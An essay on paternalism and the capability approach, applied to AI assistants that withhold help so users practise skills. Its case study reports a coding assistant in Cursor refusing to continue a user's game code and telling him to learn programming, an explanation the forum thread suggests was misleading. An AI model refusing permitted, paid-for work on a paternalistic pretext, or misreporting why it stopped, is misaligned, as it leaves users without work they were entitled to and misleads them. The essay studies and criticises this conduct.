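# Paternalism in AI assistants that build users' capabilities against their wishes

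## Capabilities, functionings and the kinds of paternalism

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people fare by what they are able to do and to be, rather than by how satisfied they feel or how much they own. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the idea in his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Both want societies to give people real opportunities and let them decide which to use. Defenders of the approach therefore think it avoids paternalism, which means overriding people's judgment about their own affairs for their own good. AI assistants, programs that answer requests in ordinary language, are a new test of that claim, because their developers can make them withhold an answer, delay it or steer a user towards practice for the sake of the user's own abilities.

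Suppose a woman taking an evening course asks an assistant to write a 1,500-word essay on the causes of the First World War by tomorrow morning. The assistant could write it, offer her a choice between the finished essay and an hour of help with writing her own, or decline to write anything and begin a lesson by asking her for a thesis and some evidence. Which response serves her best depends on what we measure.

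If the measure is preference satisfaction, meaning how far people get what they want, writing the essay is clearly the best option, because she asked for an essay and gets one. The offer takes her a few seconds to read. The refusal leaves her without the essay, and the lesson makes up for that only if she finds that she wanted a lesson after all.

A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is. Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) gives the examples of enjoying good health and lying peacefully in the grass, so a functioning needn't be strenuous. Composing an argument in one's own words is also a functioning. Someone who cared only about that functioning would favour the refusal, provided the user stays for the lesson rather than taking her request to another assistant.

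A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Nussbaum borrows Sen's example of a person who fasts and a person who starves. They eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could choose to eat. Two users who hand in the same machine-written essay can differ in the same way, if one writes well but had a busy week and the other has never been able to write out an argument.

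Nussbaum distinguishes *internal capabilities*, the traits and skills a person has developed, such as skill in sewing or the confidence to speak up, from *combined capabilities*, which are those traits and skills together with the political, social and economic conditions in which the person can use them. Someone who has learned to argue about politics but lives under a government that represses speech has the internal capability without the combined one. An assistant is part of a user's surroundings, so access to it can help her get more done without changing her internal capability. But Nussbaum allows a surrogate to supply part of the internal capability when a person with a cognitive disability can't develop enough capacity for choice, so she doesn't always treat outside help as second best.

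She also concedes that the line between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp, because people usually gain an internal capability through some kind of functioning and may lose it if they get no chance to function. This makes it hard to judge how each response to the essay request affects the user's capabilities. Offering a lesson adds an option and removes none. Writing the essay without comment also removes none, at least that evening. Refusing removes an option that evening but may leave the user able, some weeks later, to do something she couldn't do before.

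### Why Sen and Nussbaum do not go by preferences

In *The Standard of Living*, two lectures given at Cambridge, Sen (1985) argues that whether people get what they ask for is not an adequate account of how well they live. Economists usually measure welfare as utility, and Sen finds that they use the word to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or choice. He asks whether each of these is itself the thing of value, and whether it is a sound method for valuing other things.

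Sen argues against treating pleasure as the measure of well-being by imagining a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. He accepts that happiness is worth having, but if it were the only thing worth having, this person would be doing well. He also argues that feeling pleased is not a way of valuing something, because a person can say without contradiction that she still values a thing she has learned to be happy without.

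Desire comes closer, because people tend to desire what they value. But for Sen, "I desire it because I value it" makes sense as an answer, while "I value it because I desire it" mostly doesn't. Choice has a different problem, because people choose from many motives. If a person does something for national pride, a football team or a great aunt, her choice doesn't show what is good for her.

The most relevant objection is that hardship can limit what people desire. Sen observes that people beaten down by life lose the courage to desire things that others desire confidently. They may still value those things, but they have given up hope of getting them and want to avoid disappointment. His examples include the slave, the unemployed worker and the housewife who has learned to ask for little. If they get the few things they dare to want, their desires are fulfilled but their lives are still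 bad. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preference* for a desire that has shrunk or shifted to fit the limited options a person is used to.

Pomona College's *The Capabilities Approach* (2017), a set of teaching notes, reproduces the best-known evidence. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health. Of the widowers, 45.6 percent rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group in health and nutrition. The survey shows how far a deprived group's account of its own situation can differ from the reality. But it recorded how people judged their condition, not what they wanted, so it bears more directly on self-reports than on preferences.

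Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She points out that her own list of capabilities includes many functions that people over the ages have preferred not to grant to women. Some philosophers reply that the people in the standard examples are making the best of the options they know about rather than preferring their circumstances, and that a theory based on preferences can criticise those circumstances. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, warns against assuming without warrant that the preferences of marginalised groups are merely adaptive, because people can then use the label to justify ignoring them.

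The evening student's preference may not be adaptive, since she may just be busy. It would be adaptive if, say, teachers had told her for years that she couldn't write and she had stopped wanting to. She might type the same request in either case, so an assistant that sees only the request cannot tell the two apart.

Sen treats desire as evidence, since what people want often indicates what they value, but he won't measure a life by either desires or possessions. He says the richer of two poor people may buy and eat more food and still be worse nourished, because she has a parasitic disease and a higher metabolic rate. For him, the food matters because of the life it makes possible. A finished essay is also a possession, and its worth to the student depends on what she can do with it. If all she needs is the course credit, it may be worth a great deal.

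### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Capability alone is too loose a guide, since people could become able to do all sorts of things. Nussbaum's example of an unimportant ability is whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, and her example of a bad one is the capacity for cruelty. Sen offers no fixed list. Nussbaum does, and holds that a just society must secure ten *central capabilities* for every citizen up to a threshold:

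1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from violence, sexual and reproductive choice.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: perceiving, imagining and reasoning with the help of an adequate education.
5. Emotions: love, grief and attachment, without a development that fear has blighted.
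6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with and for others, on terms of self-respect and equal worth.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughter and recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property, and working on equal terms.

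Having plenty of one capability on Nussbaum's list doesn't make up for lacking another. She includes a capability if life without it would not be worthy of human dignity. She presents the list as a proposal open to argument, though critics have objected both to its contents and to having a list at all. Writing belongs under senses, imagination and thought, where she mentions literacy along with basic mathematical and scientific training, but the ability to write a well-organized history essay may be well above the threshold.

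Nussbaum's theory is also about what governments owe. *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2007) describes it as a kind of human rights approach, suited to constitutional thought. Even if a state should guarantee everything on her list, it doesn't automatically follow that an AI company's product should make customers practise those things.

Nussbaum does not think people must exercise the capabilities on her list. She sees a huge moral difference between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes the capability for health, because only the second respects a person's choice of how to live. There are exceptions, chiefly for children, and the political philosopher Rutger Claassen has identified five categories of cases in which capability theorists end up requiring functionings.

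### What makes an act paternalistic

In its narrow, classic form, paternalism is interference with people's liberty in order to keep them from harming themselves. This definition implicitly raises the question of whether they are choosing voluntarily.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin says that one party acts paternalistically towards another when its act or omission interferes with her liberty or autonomy, when it lacks her consent, and when its only reason is a belief that this will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good. His examples include compulsory motorcycle helmets and a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. Another example, a philosophy department that makes its students take courses in logic, is close to the refusing assistant.

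Dworkin calls the interference condition the trickiest. He describes a father who doubts a child's financial sense and leaves money to her sibling to spend in her interest. The child had no legal claim on the money, so it is hard to say what liberty she has lost. Refusing to write an essay raises a similar doubt, since the user can still write it herself or ask elsewhere. Whether the refusal counts as interference depends largely on how broadly the condition is defined. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* refers to interference with a person's liberty of action. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* also includes interference with a person's decision-making, against her will or with indifference to her values. A chatbot rarely restrains anyone's actions, but it can easily interfere with a decision, for instance by answering a different question from the one the user asked.

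Some writers are concerned only with legal coercion by the state, but Dworkin also recognises a broad paternalism that covers interference by hospitals, schools and private individuals, and presumably by software companies.

To count as paternalistic, an assistant's interference must be intended to benefit the user or protect them from harm. If a company makes its assistant refuse to write essays because cheating is unfair to other students, or because long answers are expensive, the refusal isn't paternalistic, even if it annoys the user. Mixed reasons are harder to classify, and Dworkin himself wonders whether the "only" in his definition is too strong. With an AI system, it is natural to look for the reason in the intentions of the people who trained and instructed it.

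Dworkin's condition covers both preventing harm and promoting benefit, but these are different aims. If a fluent writer has stopped drafting anything unaided, an assistant that declines to draft for her so that her skill doesn't fade is being *harm-preventing* in its paternalism. An assistant that makes the evening student practise until she gains a skill she never had is being *benefit-promoting*. The border between the two depends on what counts as harm, which people dispute even in familiar cases such as Begon's example of cosmetic surgery. A lost hour of writing practice is a harm only if one already thinks the student ought to be getting better at writing.

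### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft and hard paternalism differ in how they treat voluntary choices. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism as the doctrine that paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to step onto a bridge that he may not know is unsafe. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows, but must let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

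The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the fullest account of soft paternalism. According to Begon, he held that a choice is not fully voluntary if the person is coerced, lacks the relevant facts, is in a disturbed emotional state, reasons badly, or hasn't thought the matter over. Few decisions are free of all these defects, so Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree.

Suppose the evening student has pasted in her course outline, which mentions a handwritten exam on the same topic in a month. An assistant acts as a soft paternalist would if it asks whether she has noticed the exam and writes the essay as soon as she says yes. It would be hard paternalism if she said she knew about the exam, didn't mind failing it and had better uses for her evening, and the assistant still declined for her sake.

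Writers also use "soft" for paternalism that helps people towards goals they have set for themselves. Dworkin calls this *weak* paternalism, which corrects a person's means, and contrasts it with *strong* paternalism, which corrects her ends. This distinction is independent of Feinberg's. Refusing the student the essay overrides her choice of means if she wants to pass the exam, and her ends if she doesn't care about passing. Neither refusal is soft in Feinberg's sense if she knows what she is doing.

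Begon collects reasons to be suspicious of soft paternalism, even though it looks mild. It permits interference to check whether a choice is voluntary, and sometimes a general ban on an activity that people often take up without thinking. Whoever sets the threshold of competence may set it to confirm an existing distrust of certain people or choices. And Arneson has pointed out that a person's settled values may include a liking for impulsive decisions. People type many requests in a hurry, and an assistant that checked each one against Feinberg's conditions would interrupt almost everyone.

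Hard paternalism also has defenders. The broadest defence is that it sometimes does more good than harm. A narrower one is that restricting a person's autonomy now can preserve or enlarge it later, which Dworkin traces to Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. Contractualists ask what people would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motivation. Kantians usually reject hard paternalism altogether, because it denies rational adults the right to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones.

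### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed the *nudge* as a way to help people that they believed would avoid these quarrels. They defined it as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. An assistant that opened in tutoring mode would be nudging the student if a "just write it" button sat beside the text box, but not if the student had to go through six menus to find the button.

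Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, separates educative nudges, such as warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan. Both should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Dworkin doubts that this is paternalism. He says that a warning label interferes with nobody's liberty, and that one could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" in the theory and lose nothing important. He worries instead that some nudges work without people noticing and some work because people are lazy about defaults, and the tutoring mode might well work in both ways.

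Sunstein also describes antipaternalists who prefer "boosts", which improve people's general capacity to decide, for example by teaching statistics or financial literacy. But they have in mind lessons that people are free to skip. Sunstein adds that people can decide whether to make a choice themselves, and that respecting a wish not to choose is the opposite of paternalism. A student who hands over her essay so that she can think about something else could make a similar argument about respecting her wish not to write.

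### Paternalism and perfectionism

Critics of the capability approach tend to conflate two complaints. The charge of paternalism is that the approach pushes people into functionings, making them be healthy or reason for themselves when they would rather not. The charge of *perfectionism* is that drawing up a list of capabilities already favours some conceptions of the good life over others, even if nobody is forced to live by the list.

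The Pomona notes use "paternalistic" for both complaints, which shows how easily the two are confused. They call the approach paternalistic in one sense, because it treats some things as good for people whether or not they want them, but not in another, because people remain free to leave a capability unused. Nussbaum's defence against perfectionism differs from her appeal to choice. She presents the list as a limited basis for political principles, not as a full account of what makes life valuable, so that people with different religious and secular views can share it.

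An assistant can answer one charge of paternalism and still face the other. If it offers the evening student a lesson, and writes the essay when she says no, it hasn't pushed her into anything. But somebody still decided that she should hear the offer, and that the ability to offer her was writing rather than chairing a meeting or getting to bed on time. Whether an assistant that aims to build its user's capabilities can avoid both charges depends on what the user wanted, what the assistant overrode, whether the promised benefit arrived, and who decided that it was a benefit.

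## Whether offering opportunities avoids paternalism

Nussbaum's answer to the charge of paternalism is that governments should make people able to function and leave it to them whether they do. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, quotes her early formula, that "capability to function, not actual functioning" should be the goal of legislation and public planning. Someone with the vote, for example, may stay at home on election day. The reply can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

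1. A policy is paternalistic only if it overrides people's judgment about their own affairs for their own good.
2. A capability theory asks governments to secure capabilities, and they can do that without making anybody function.
3. Giving people an opportunity, and leaving its use to them, doesn't override their judgment.
4. So a government that follows a capability theory isn't paternalistic.

The first premise is a definition, and the third is hard to deny. The second is plausible because choice is part of what a capability is, but a person's freedom to choose whether to use an ability doesn't determine how she gets or keeps it.

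Begon lists several exceptions that Nussbaum makes for adults. Nussbaum thinks that health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason matter so much that governments are sometimes justified in promoting the functioning itself, for instance through safety rules and drug laws. She is also reluctant to let adults give up a major capability permanently, even without coercion. And she expects people to come to value functionings such as literacy and free speech once they have experienced them, which is what a developer would probably say about an assistant that makes its users practise.

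Her early work openly defended a conception of human flourishing, and critics attacked it from two opposite sides. Some thought she was imposing that conception on people. Others thought that if she knew what flourishing was, she should care whether people flourished, not just whether they could. She has since moved towards the first group's position, though she still keeps the exceptions.

### Claassen's five grounds

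In 2014, Claassen examined Nussbaum's exceptions and argued that a capability theory can't easily do without them. He found five grounds on which such a theory has to promote functionings.

The least controversial is the absence of voluntary choice. Small children and people in a delirium can't decide whether to use an opportunity, so somebody has to decide for them. *Capability training* applies where people can't gain or keep an ability without practice. Nobody learns to read just by having access to books, which is why schools make children read. *Support* applies where other capabilities depend on one functioning. A man who ruins his health may also lose the ability to work, travel or go to political meetings, so anyone who wants him to have those capabilities has a reason to promote his health and not just his access to a doctor.

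Voluntary surrender occurs when an adult wants to give up a capability. Nussbaum would prohibit people from selling themselves into slavery, for example, even though the seller is exercising a choice. The case of participation is clearest in politics, where one person's opportunity depends on what others do. A citizen can't debate at a public meeting if nobody else attends.

Claassen sorts these grounds into soft and hard paternalism. Acting for someone who can't choose voluntarily is soft. Training, support and surrender are hard when the person is a competent adult who has made up her mind. Participation is hard paternalism only as far as it is for the good of the person who has to take part. If the point is to benefit everyone else at the meeting, it isn't paternalism at all. Each ground could give an assistant a reason to override its user:

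| Ground | Why the functioning is required | Soft or hard | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of voluntary choice | The person can't choose for herself at the time | Soft | Hold back a resignation letter from a user who says she hasn't slept for three days |
| Training | The ability comes, and stays, only with practice | Hard | Refuse to edit the evening student's essay until she has drafted a page herself |
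| Support | Other capabilities depend on this functioning | Hard | Refuse to plan a week of meals without breakfasts, because the user's work depends on his health |
| Voluntary surrender | The person would lose the capability for good | Hard | Refuse to take over a user's finances on terms that lock him out permanently |
| Participation | The capability exists only if people take part | Hard, if it is for the user's own good | Refuse to summarise a residents' meeting for a user who could have gone |

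Claassen's main worry is that some of these grounds apply too widely. Capability theorists promise to require functionings only in exceptional cases. Absence of voluntary choice applies fairly rarely, since most adults can choose most of the time, and so does surrender if it covers only permanent losses. But training could apply to nearly everything on Nussbaum's list, because people get better at reasoning, imagining, arguing about politics and even playing by doing them. Support applies widely because capabilities depend on each other, and health and practical reason support almost all the rest. Participation does too, because affiliation, play and politics all need other people. A theorist who acted on these last three grounds wherever they applied would require functionings as a rule.

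An assistant has even more occasions to train people than a state does. Compulsory schooling ends at some age, whereas every task a user gives an assistant, from writing a birthday poem to working out a spreadsheet formula, is one the user could have practised.

A defender of Nussbaum could answer that adults need only the opportunity to train. On this view, the evening student has what she is owed if she can take a writing course or ask for a lesson, whether or not she ever does. This preserves the second premise, but only by changing what governments have to secure from the ability to write to the opportunity to learn. Someone who has never learned to write can have that opportunity and still be unable to write a statement she needs for a court tomorrow.

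### Three brakes

Claassen thinks that whether a theory limits this tendency depends on how high its thresholds are, how many capabilities it lists, and how it treats people who lose a capability through their own choices.

A theorist has reason to require practice only from people below the threshold, so a low threshold exempts most adults. If the threshold for writing is a clear letter, the evening student probably passed it years ago, but if it is a well-organised history essay, she is below it, as are many people who live good lives. This limit works only if someone has set a threshold, and a developer who simply wants users to keep improving has given the assistant no point at which to stop requiring practice.

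A shorter list gives theorists fewer functionings to require. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* points out that once theorists start naming capabilities, it isn't obvious where to stop, and that they have to work to explain why the state doesn't owe a keen skier her lift passes. Claassen's later theory has a single central capability, which he calls navigational agency. This is roughly the ability to find one's own way among the practices of one's society. His list is shorter than Nussbaum's, but it would restrain an assistant only if its developers read the capability narrowly, since one can argue that almost any skill helps a person find her way.

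Responsibility matters most when someone surrenders an ability. If an adult knowingly lets an ability go, and we think the loss is her own affair, other people have less reason to prevent it or make up for it later. This is plausible when someone gives up the piano, but less clear when someone stops drafting her own letters because an assistant does it faster, and finds three years later that she no longer can. She chose to make each request, but she never chose to lose the ability. Telling her about the risk early would make the later loss more nearly her own choice, without refusing her anything.

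### Freedom whatever it is used for

The three brakes make required functionings rarer, but the political philosopher Ian Carter thinks some paternalism would remain even if no functionings were required. *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (Carter 2014) examines three accounts of how capabilities relate to functionings, all found in the work of capability theorists and paternalistic to different degrees. In general, the more a theorist values capabilities for the functionings they lead to, the more reason she has to push people into functioning. On the least paternalistic account, which Begon quotes, having certain specific capabilities matters, whatever people do with them. But a theorist still needs a list of valuable functionings to pick out those capabilities.

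Carter explains why capability theorists go back and forth between these accounts. They lean towards capabilities because they oppose paternalism, and towards functionings because they also oppose fetishism, the mistake of valuing a means as though it were an end. Sen had accused theories that count only people's goods of fetishism, and someone who cares about opportunities without caring whether anybody ever uses them is open to a similar accusation. Nussbaum, for example, holds both that freedom is valuable in itself and that capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used them.

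Carter's fourth account adds what he calls the non-specific value of freedom, which is the value freedom has regardless of what a person is free to do. He argues that only this account removes every trace of paternalism, and that nothing in the capability approach rules it out.

The trace he wants to remove may be perfectionism rather than paternalism. Begon says that Nussbaum's approach would still be perfectionist if Nussbaum dropped every one of her paternalistic policies. (Begon's own remedy is to redefine capabilities as control over certain areas of life.)

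The fourth account also has a drawback, because its only reason for preferring literacy to the ability to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" upside down is the number of further options each one opens up. An assistant built on this account, perhaps trained with a reward for keeping the user's options open, would have to count the loss of a ready-made essay as a loss of freedom, just as it counts the loss of the skill to write one.

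The economist Robert Sugden made a related criticism of Sen, who has no fixed list but describes capabilities in terms of what people "have reason to value". Sugden objects that people can have reason to value something they don't want, and that whoever judges what they have reason to value can then overrule them. Sen answers that the reasoning belongs to the people themselves, who examine their aims and discuss them in public, and that no theorist or official is entitled to do it for them.

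I think Sen's answer works when people have time to reason. It works less well for an assistant that has only one line of text to go on and must respond at once. If the assistant treats the evening student's request as her considered view, the decision is hers, but if it withholds the essay on the grounds that she would want to learn if she thought about it, it has done her reasoning for her, which is what Sugden worried about.

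### How an assistant differs from a state

Most of this debate is about governments, which, unlike an assistant, can fine or imprison people. A user who dislikes being made to practise can try another product or do without. A refusal from one assistant among many is therefore a much smaller interference than a law.

An assistant is also better placed than a government to ask for consent. Davis and Wells, who write about human development policy, see a risk of paternalism in projects meant to transform people's lives, since the people in charge may substitute their own values for those of the people they are helping. They propose two constraints: free prior informed consent and democratic development. An assistant can ask each user in a sentence whether she wants to practise, while a government can hardly get individual consent from millions of citizens for a school curriculum. The democratic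 constraint is harder for an assistant to satisfy, because users don't normally vote on what a company's product will try to teach them.

Other differences make an assistant more worrying than a state. Most laws stay in the background of a person's day, while an assistant may be involved in every message she writes, so even very mild steering can add up. It may also have information about her deadlines, her habits and what she gave up on last time, which could help it fit a lesson to her own aims or equally help it choose a moment when she is too tired to object.

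Leaving an assistant can also become harder over time. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which applies the capability approach to AI systems in general, points out that people who rely on a system for something critical to their lives become especially vulnerable to its faults. A user who can no longer write unaided can switch assistants but can't easily stop using them altogether. Even switching may be impossible if her employer chose the assistant, and it may not help if every major developer has adopted the same policy.

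### London and Heidari's model

Alex John London and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University try to define precisely when an AI system benefits someone. Their model starts with a person's resources $x$, her characteristics $c$ (such as being able to read) and the conditions $s$ of her society. The way she uses her resources, $f$, turns these into a combination of functionings, $b = f(x; s, c)$. Her freedom, $Q$, is the set of all combinations she could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them.

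London and Heidari cite Sugden as their reason for not measuring freedom by $Q$ directly. Instead, they look at two subsets of it. The first, *real freedom* or $Q^*$, contains the combinations that keep the person at or above the threshold for every basic capability (they suggest Nussbaum's ten as an example). The second, $M(Q,v)$, contains the lives that are *maximal* by the person's own considered values. Her values, $v$, are separate ratings of a life on each of her goals. A life is maximal if no available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

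An interaction with an AI system is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions, where a prime marks the situation afterwards:

- The person must still have some way of living above all the thresholds: $Q^{*\prime} \neq \emptyset$.
- For every maximal life $b$ that she had before, there must be some available life $b'$ that is at least as good on every one of her goals: $v(b') \succeq v(b)$.

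Meeting these necessary conditions doesn't prove that an interaction is acceptable. London and Heidari also give two sufficient conditions for *meaningful benefit*: the interaction improves the person's real freedom as measured by the basic capabilities, or it improves her maximal lives as measured by her own values. "Improves" means that every old option has a replacement at least as good, and at least one replacement is strictly better. For people already above all the thresholds, the test is generally their own values. A speaker that plays music on command gives most people only a weak benefit, because it adds an option without advancing anything they care much about.

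Suppose the evening student has two goals, learning to write and spending time with her children, and would pass the course either way. Letting the assistant write the essay rates 1 for writing and 3 for the children, while writing it alone rates 3 and 1. Neither option beats the other on both goals, so both lives are maximal. Now suppose the assistant refuses to write the essay but offers a good lesson, which rates 3 and 2. The lesson is better than writing alone, but it doesn't replace the evening with her children, so the refusal breaks the second condition even though she does want to learn to write. If the assistant offers the lesson and is still willing to write the essay, the offer is a meaningful benefit, because she loses nothing and gains a better way of learning.

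The result changes if she can get the essay just as easily from another assistant, because the life rated 1 and 3 is still available to her. So on this model, the same refusal could be permissible while other assistants will write essays and become impermissible once they all stop.

An important limitation of London and Heidari's model is that it treats a person's characteristics and values as fixed during an interaction. They recognise that people acquire skills by practising, but they leave out how actions and capabilities affect each other over a lifetime. They say that the choice of time span is an ethical question and set it aside. The case for training depends on these long-term effects, because the student gives up an evening now for an ability she will have later. The model can count the lost evening but has no agreed way to weigh the later ability against it.

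London and Heidari allow some paternalism towards competent adults. In their example, a man is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train when he means to go uptown, and his friend drags him off. She is justified because four conditions are met. She knows what he would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly. He is unaware of a fact that would change his choice. There is no time to tell him. The burden on him is no greater than the risk of letting him go, though it would be greater if she injured him or stopped the whole train.

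Paternalism is unjustified if the helper has misjudged the person's values, if the person is acting on informed and considered values, if the helper could simply have told him about the mistake, or if the means harm him more than the mistake would. The third condition is the biggest obstacle to justifying an assistant that withholds help, because a chat assistant communicates in words and is rarely short of time. If the student has overlooked her handwritten exam, the assistant can mention it. Once she knows, withholding the essay for her own good is unjustified.

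London and Heidari expect justified cases of paternalism to be rare, partly because a helper's guesses about another person's values will often be wrong. Several of their AI examples are restrictions that users place on themselves, such as software that stops them from sending emails when drunk. These are doubtful cases of paternalism under Gerald Dworkin's definition, which requires a lack of consent.

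### Which premise fails

The third premise of the standard reply still holds. Offering a lesson isn't paternalistic if the user can decline it and still get her essay, though repeating the offer at every request would eventually become a burden.

The second premise fails, because people can secure some capabilities only by exercising them. Someone who never practises won't gain the ability, and someone who stops may lose it. A developer who wants every user to be able to write will sometimes have to make unwilling adults write, which is hard paternalism. A developer who only offers practice can avoid that, but has to accept that some users will decline and end up less able than they could have been.

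## A coding assistant that told its user to learn programming

In March 2025 a programmer who posts under the name janswist was making a racing game with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. He had installed it the day before, on a trial of the paid plan, and had spent about an hour "vibe coding", or describing what he wanted and letting the AI write the program. After 750 to 800 lines the assistant stopped. janswist (2025) posted a screenshot of the reply in *Cursor told me I should learn coding*, a thread on the company's user forum, and asked whether anyone else had run into this limit.

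A news report, *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025), quotes the reply. The assistant said it wouldn't generate the code, which it described as handling skid marks in a racing game, because that would be "completing your work". It told the user "you should develop the logic yourself", so that he would understand the system. It also gave the argument for capability training, that generating code for others can lead to dependency and reduce their opportunities to learn.

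The story reached the top of Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and then the press. Later in the thread, someone writing on Cursor's behalf gave janswist a more mundane explanation. He seemed to have pressed the button for a quick question instead of the one for submitting a request. In that mode, Cursor instructs the model, in this case Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer only in text and not write any code. The model had apparently generated the advice to do the work himself because his request to keep going conflicted with that instruction. The other button would probably have got him his code. janswist agreed, and said he hadn't known which part of Cursor was for what.

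This is only one user's report, and the explanation was hedged with "seemingly" and "likely". He says he nagged the assistant to continue and got much the same answer. Another user had three files of more than 1,500 lines each and had never seen a refusal, so there is no sign of a general limit at 800 lines. Nothing in the thread suggests that Cursor meant its assistant to teach anyone.

janswist, who received this advice, told the forum that he was already a senior developer, though he had never made a game. He wanted to see how the tool worked, type a bit less and maybe make some money.

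### Whether refusing help can be paternalism

Under Gerald Dworkin's definition, a refusal is paternalistic only if it interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, and janswist does not seem to have lost any liberty. He could still write the skid mark code himself, paste the existing code into another chatbot or, as it turned out, press a different button. Dworkin's clear cases of interference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include lying, imposing requirements and withholding information that a person has a right to have. Declining to write code does not fit any of these cases unless the user has a right to the code.

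The philosopher Seana Shiffrin came to the question from contract law. Courts sometimes decline to enforce a contract whose terms are grossly one-sided. Critics call this paternalistic, and in an essay of 2000 Shiffrin argued that the label reflects a misleading idea of paternalism. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, quotes her own definition, on which A treats B paternalistically if A's behaviour meets four conditions:

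1. It aims to have an effect, or to avoid one, on B or on B's sphere of legitimate agency.
2. It substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's.
3. It concerns B's own interests, or other matters that are legitimately under B's control.
4. A acts on the grounds that A's judgment or agency in the matter is, or is likely to be, in some respect better than B's.

None of these conditions requires A to restrict B's freedom. Shiffrin objects to the disrespect involved when one person makes her will prevail over another's, in the other's own affairs, because she thinks it superior. Hausman reports that Shiffrin's account covers refusals to help. His example, which echoes one of hers, is close to the Cursor case. Martha won't help Mary with a maths problem because she believes Mary would be better off working it out alone. Martha has acted paternalistically, even though Mary is as free as before. A politician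 does the same on a larger scale if he cuts unemployment insurance because he thinks it harms the unemployed by discouraging work.

If Cursor's reply gave the real reason for the refusal, the refusal was paternalistic on Shiffrin's account. It was meant to change how janswist worked, and it put the assistant's judgment that he should write the code in place of his own judgment that he would rather not. The game and his skills were his own business, and the appeal to his own good makes sense only if the assistant's view of that good was better than his.

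The forum explanation suggests a different reason, though. Hausman notes that Martha may also refuse in order to save herself trouble, and he mentions a possible test for such mixed cases. Under this test, a policy is paternalistic only if people would have carried it out even without a non-paternalistic reason. Without the instruction to answer in text, the assistant would probably have kept writing the game, as it had for the previous hour. So the refusal fails the test, and only the justification was paternalistic.

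The justification itself did some harm. If janswist had been told that this mode couldn't write code, he could have found the right button in seconds. Instead he got advice about his education and concluded that the product couldn't go beyond 800 lines. A customer arguably has a right to know why a product has stopped working. If so, by Dworkin's standards, the misleading explanation interfered with his autonomy more clearly than the refusal did, although nobody seems to have intended the explanation for his good.

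### The reply that nobody is owed help

Martha has her own homework, and she can spend her evening as she likes. A defender of refusals can say that any helper has the same freedom. This reply is nearly decisive when paternalism is defined as a kind of interference. If Mary had no claim to Martha's help, Martha has taken nothing from her, just as Dworkin's father takes nothing from the child whose inheritance he entrusts to a sibling.

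The reply has much less force against Shiffrin's account. Martha is entitled to refuse, and refusing because she was busy would not be paternalistic. But she refused because of her view about Mary's education, which was Mary's to decide, and on Shiffrin's account that makes the refusal paternalistic. A refusal can be paternalistic without being wrong. Most people would allow a friend to do this, since Martha may know that Mary has an exam on Friday and gives up too easily, and Mary can argue with her or do the same to her next week.

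Cursor's assistant had only an hour or so of code to go on and, as far as the thread shows, no information about the user's career or plans. It also had no free time of its own to protect. A company pays for the computing each answer uses, but it can limit that use openly with a quota, which isn't paternalistic.

Payment also matters, because a customer who has bought code generation has a claim that Mary lacks. Refusing him starts to look like interference even on Dworkin's definition. The stated reason for the refusal, that it would be completing his work, is odd for a product people buy to complete their work. A typist who returned a letter half-typed because her client needed the practice would have broken an agreement, even if she meant well. janswist was only on a trial, so his claim was weaker, but a trial is still an offer to show what the product does. The result would change if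 the company had sold him a tutor that never writes code, because he would have consented to the refusals by choosing it.

The refuser also has to be right about what is good for the other person. Hausman argues that policymakers can't know the detailed aspirations of the people they hope to help, so they rely on a "folk theory" of well-being, made up of rough generalisations such as "health usually matters more than sweets". These can justify a cafeteria in putting fruit at the front, but they can't show that fruit is better today for Mortimer, who has just lost his job and may need the chocolate cake. The assistant applied the same kind of generalisation, "people should understand their own code", to a man it knew very little about.

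Hausman adds that a paternalist needs a way to get people to make the better choice. Judging by the thread, janswist learned from the refusal only which part of Cursor writes code.

### What programmers learn when an AI writes the code

The generalisation itself has some support. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested it on 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps Python programs do several things at once. All of them used Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio before.

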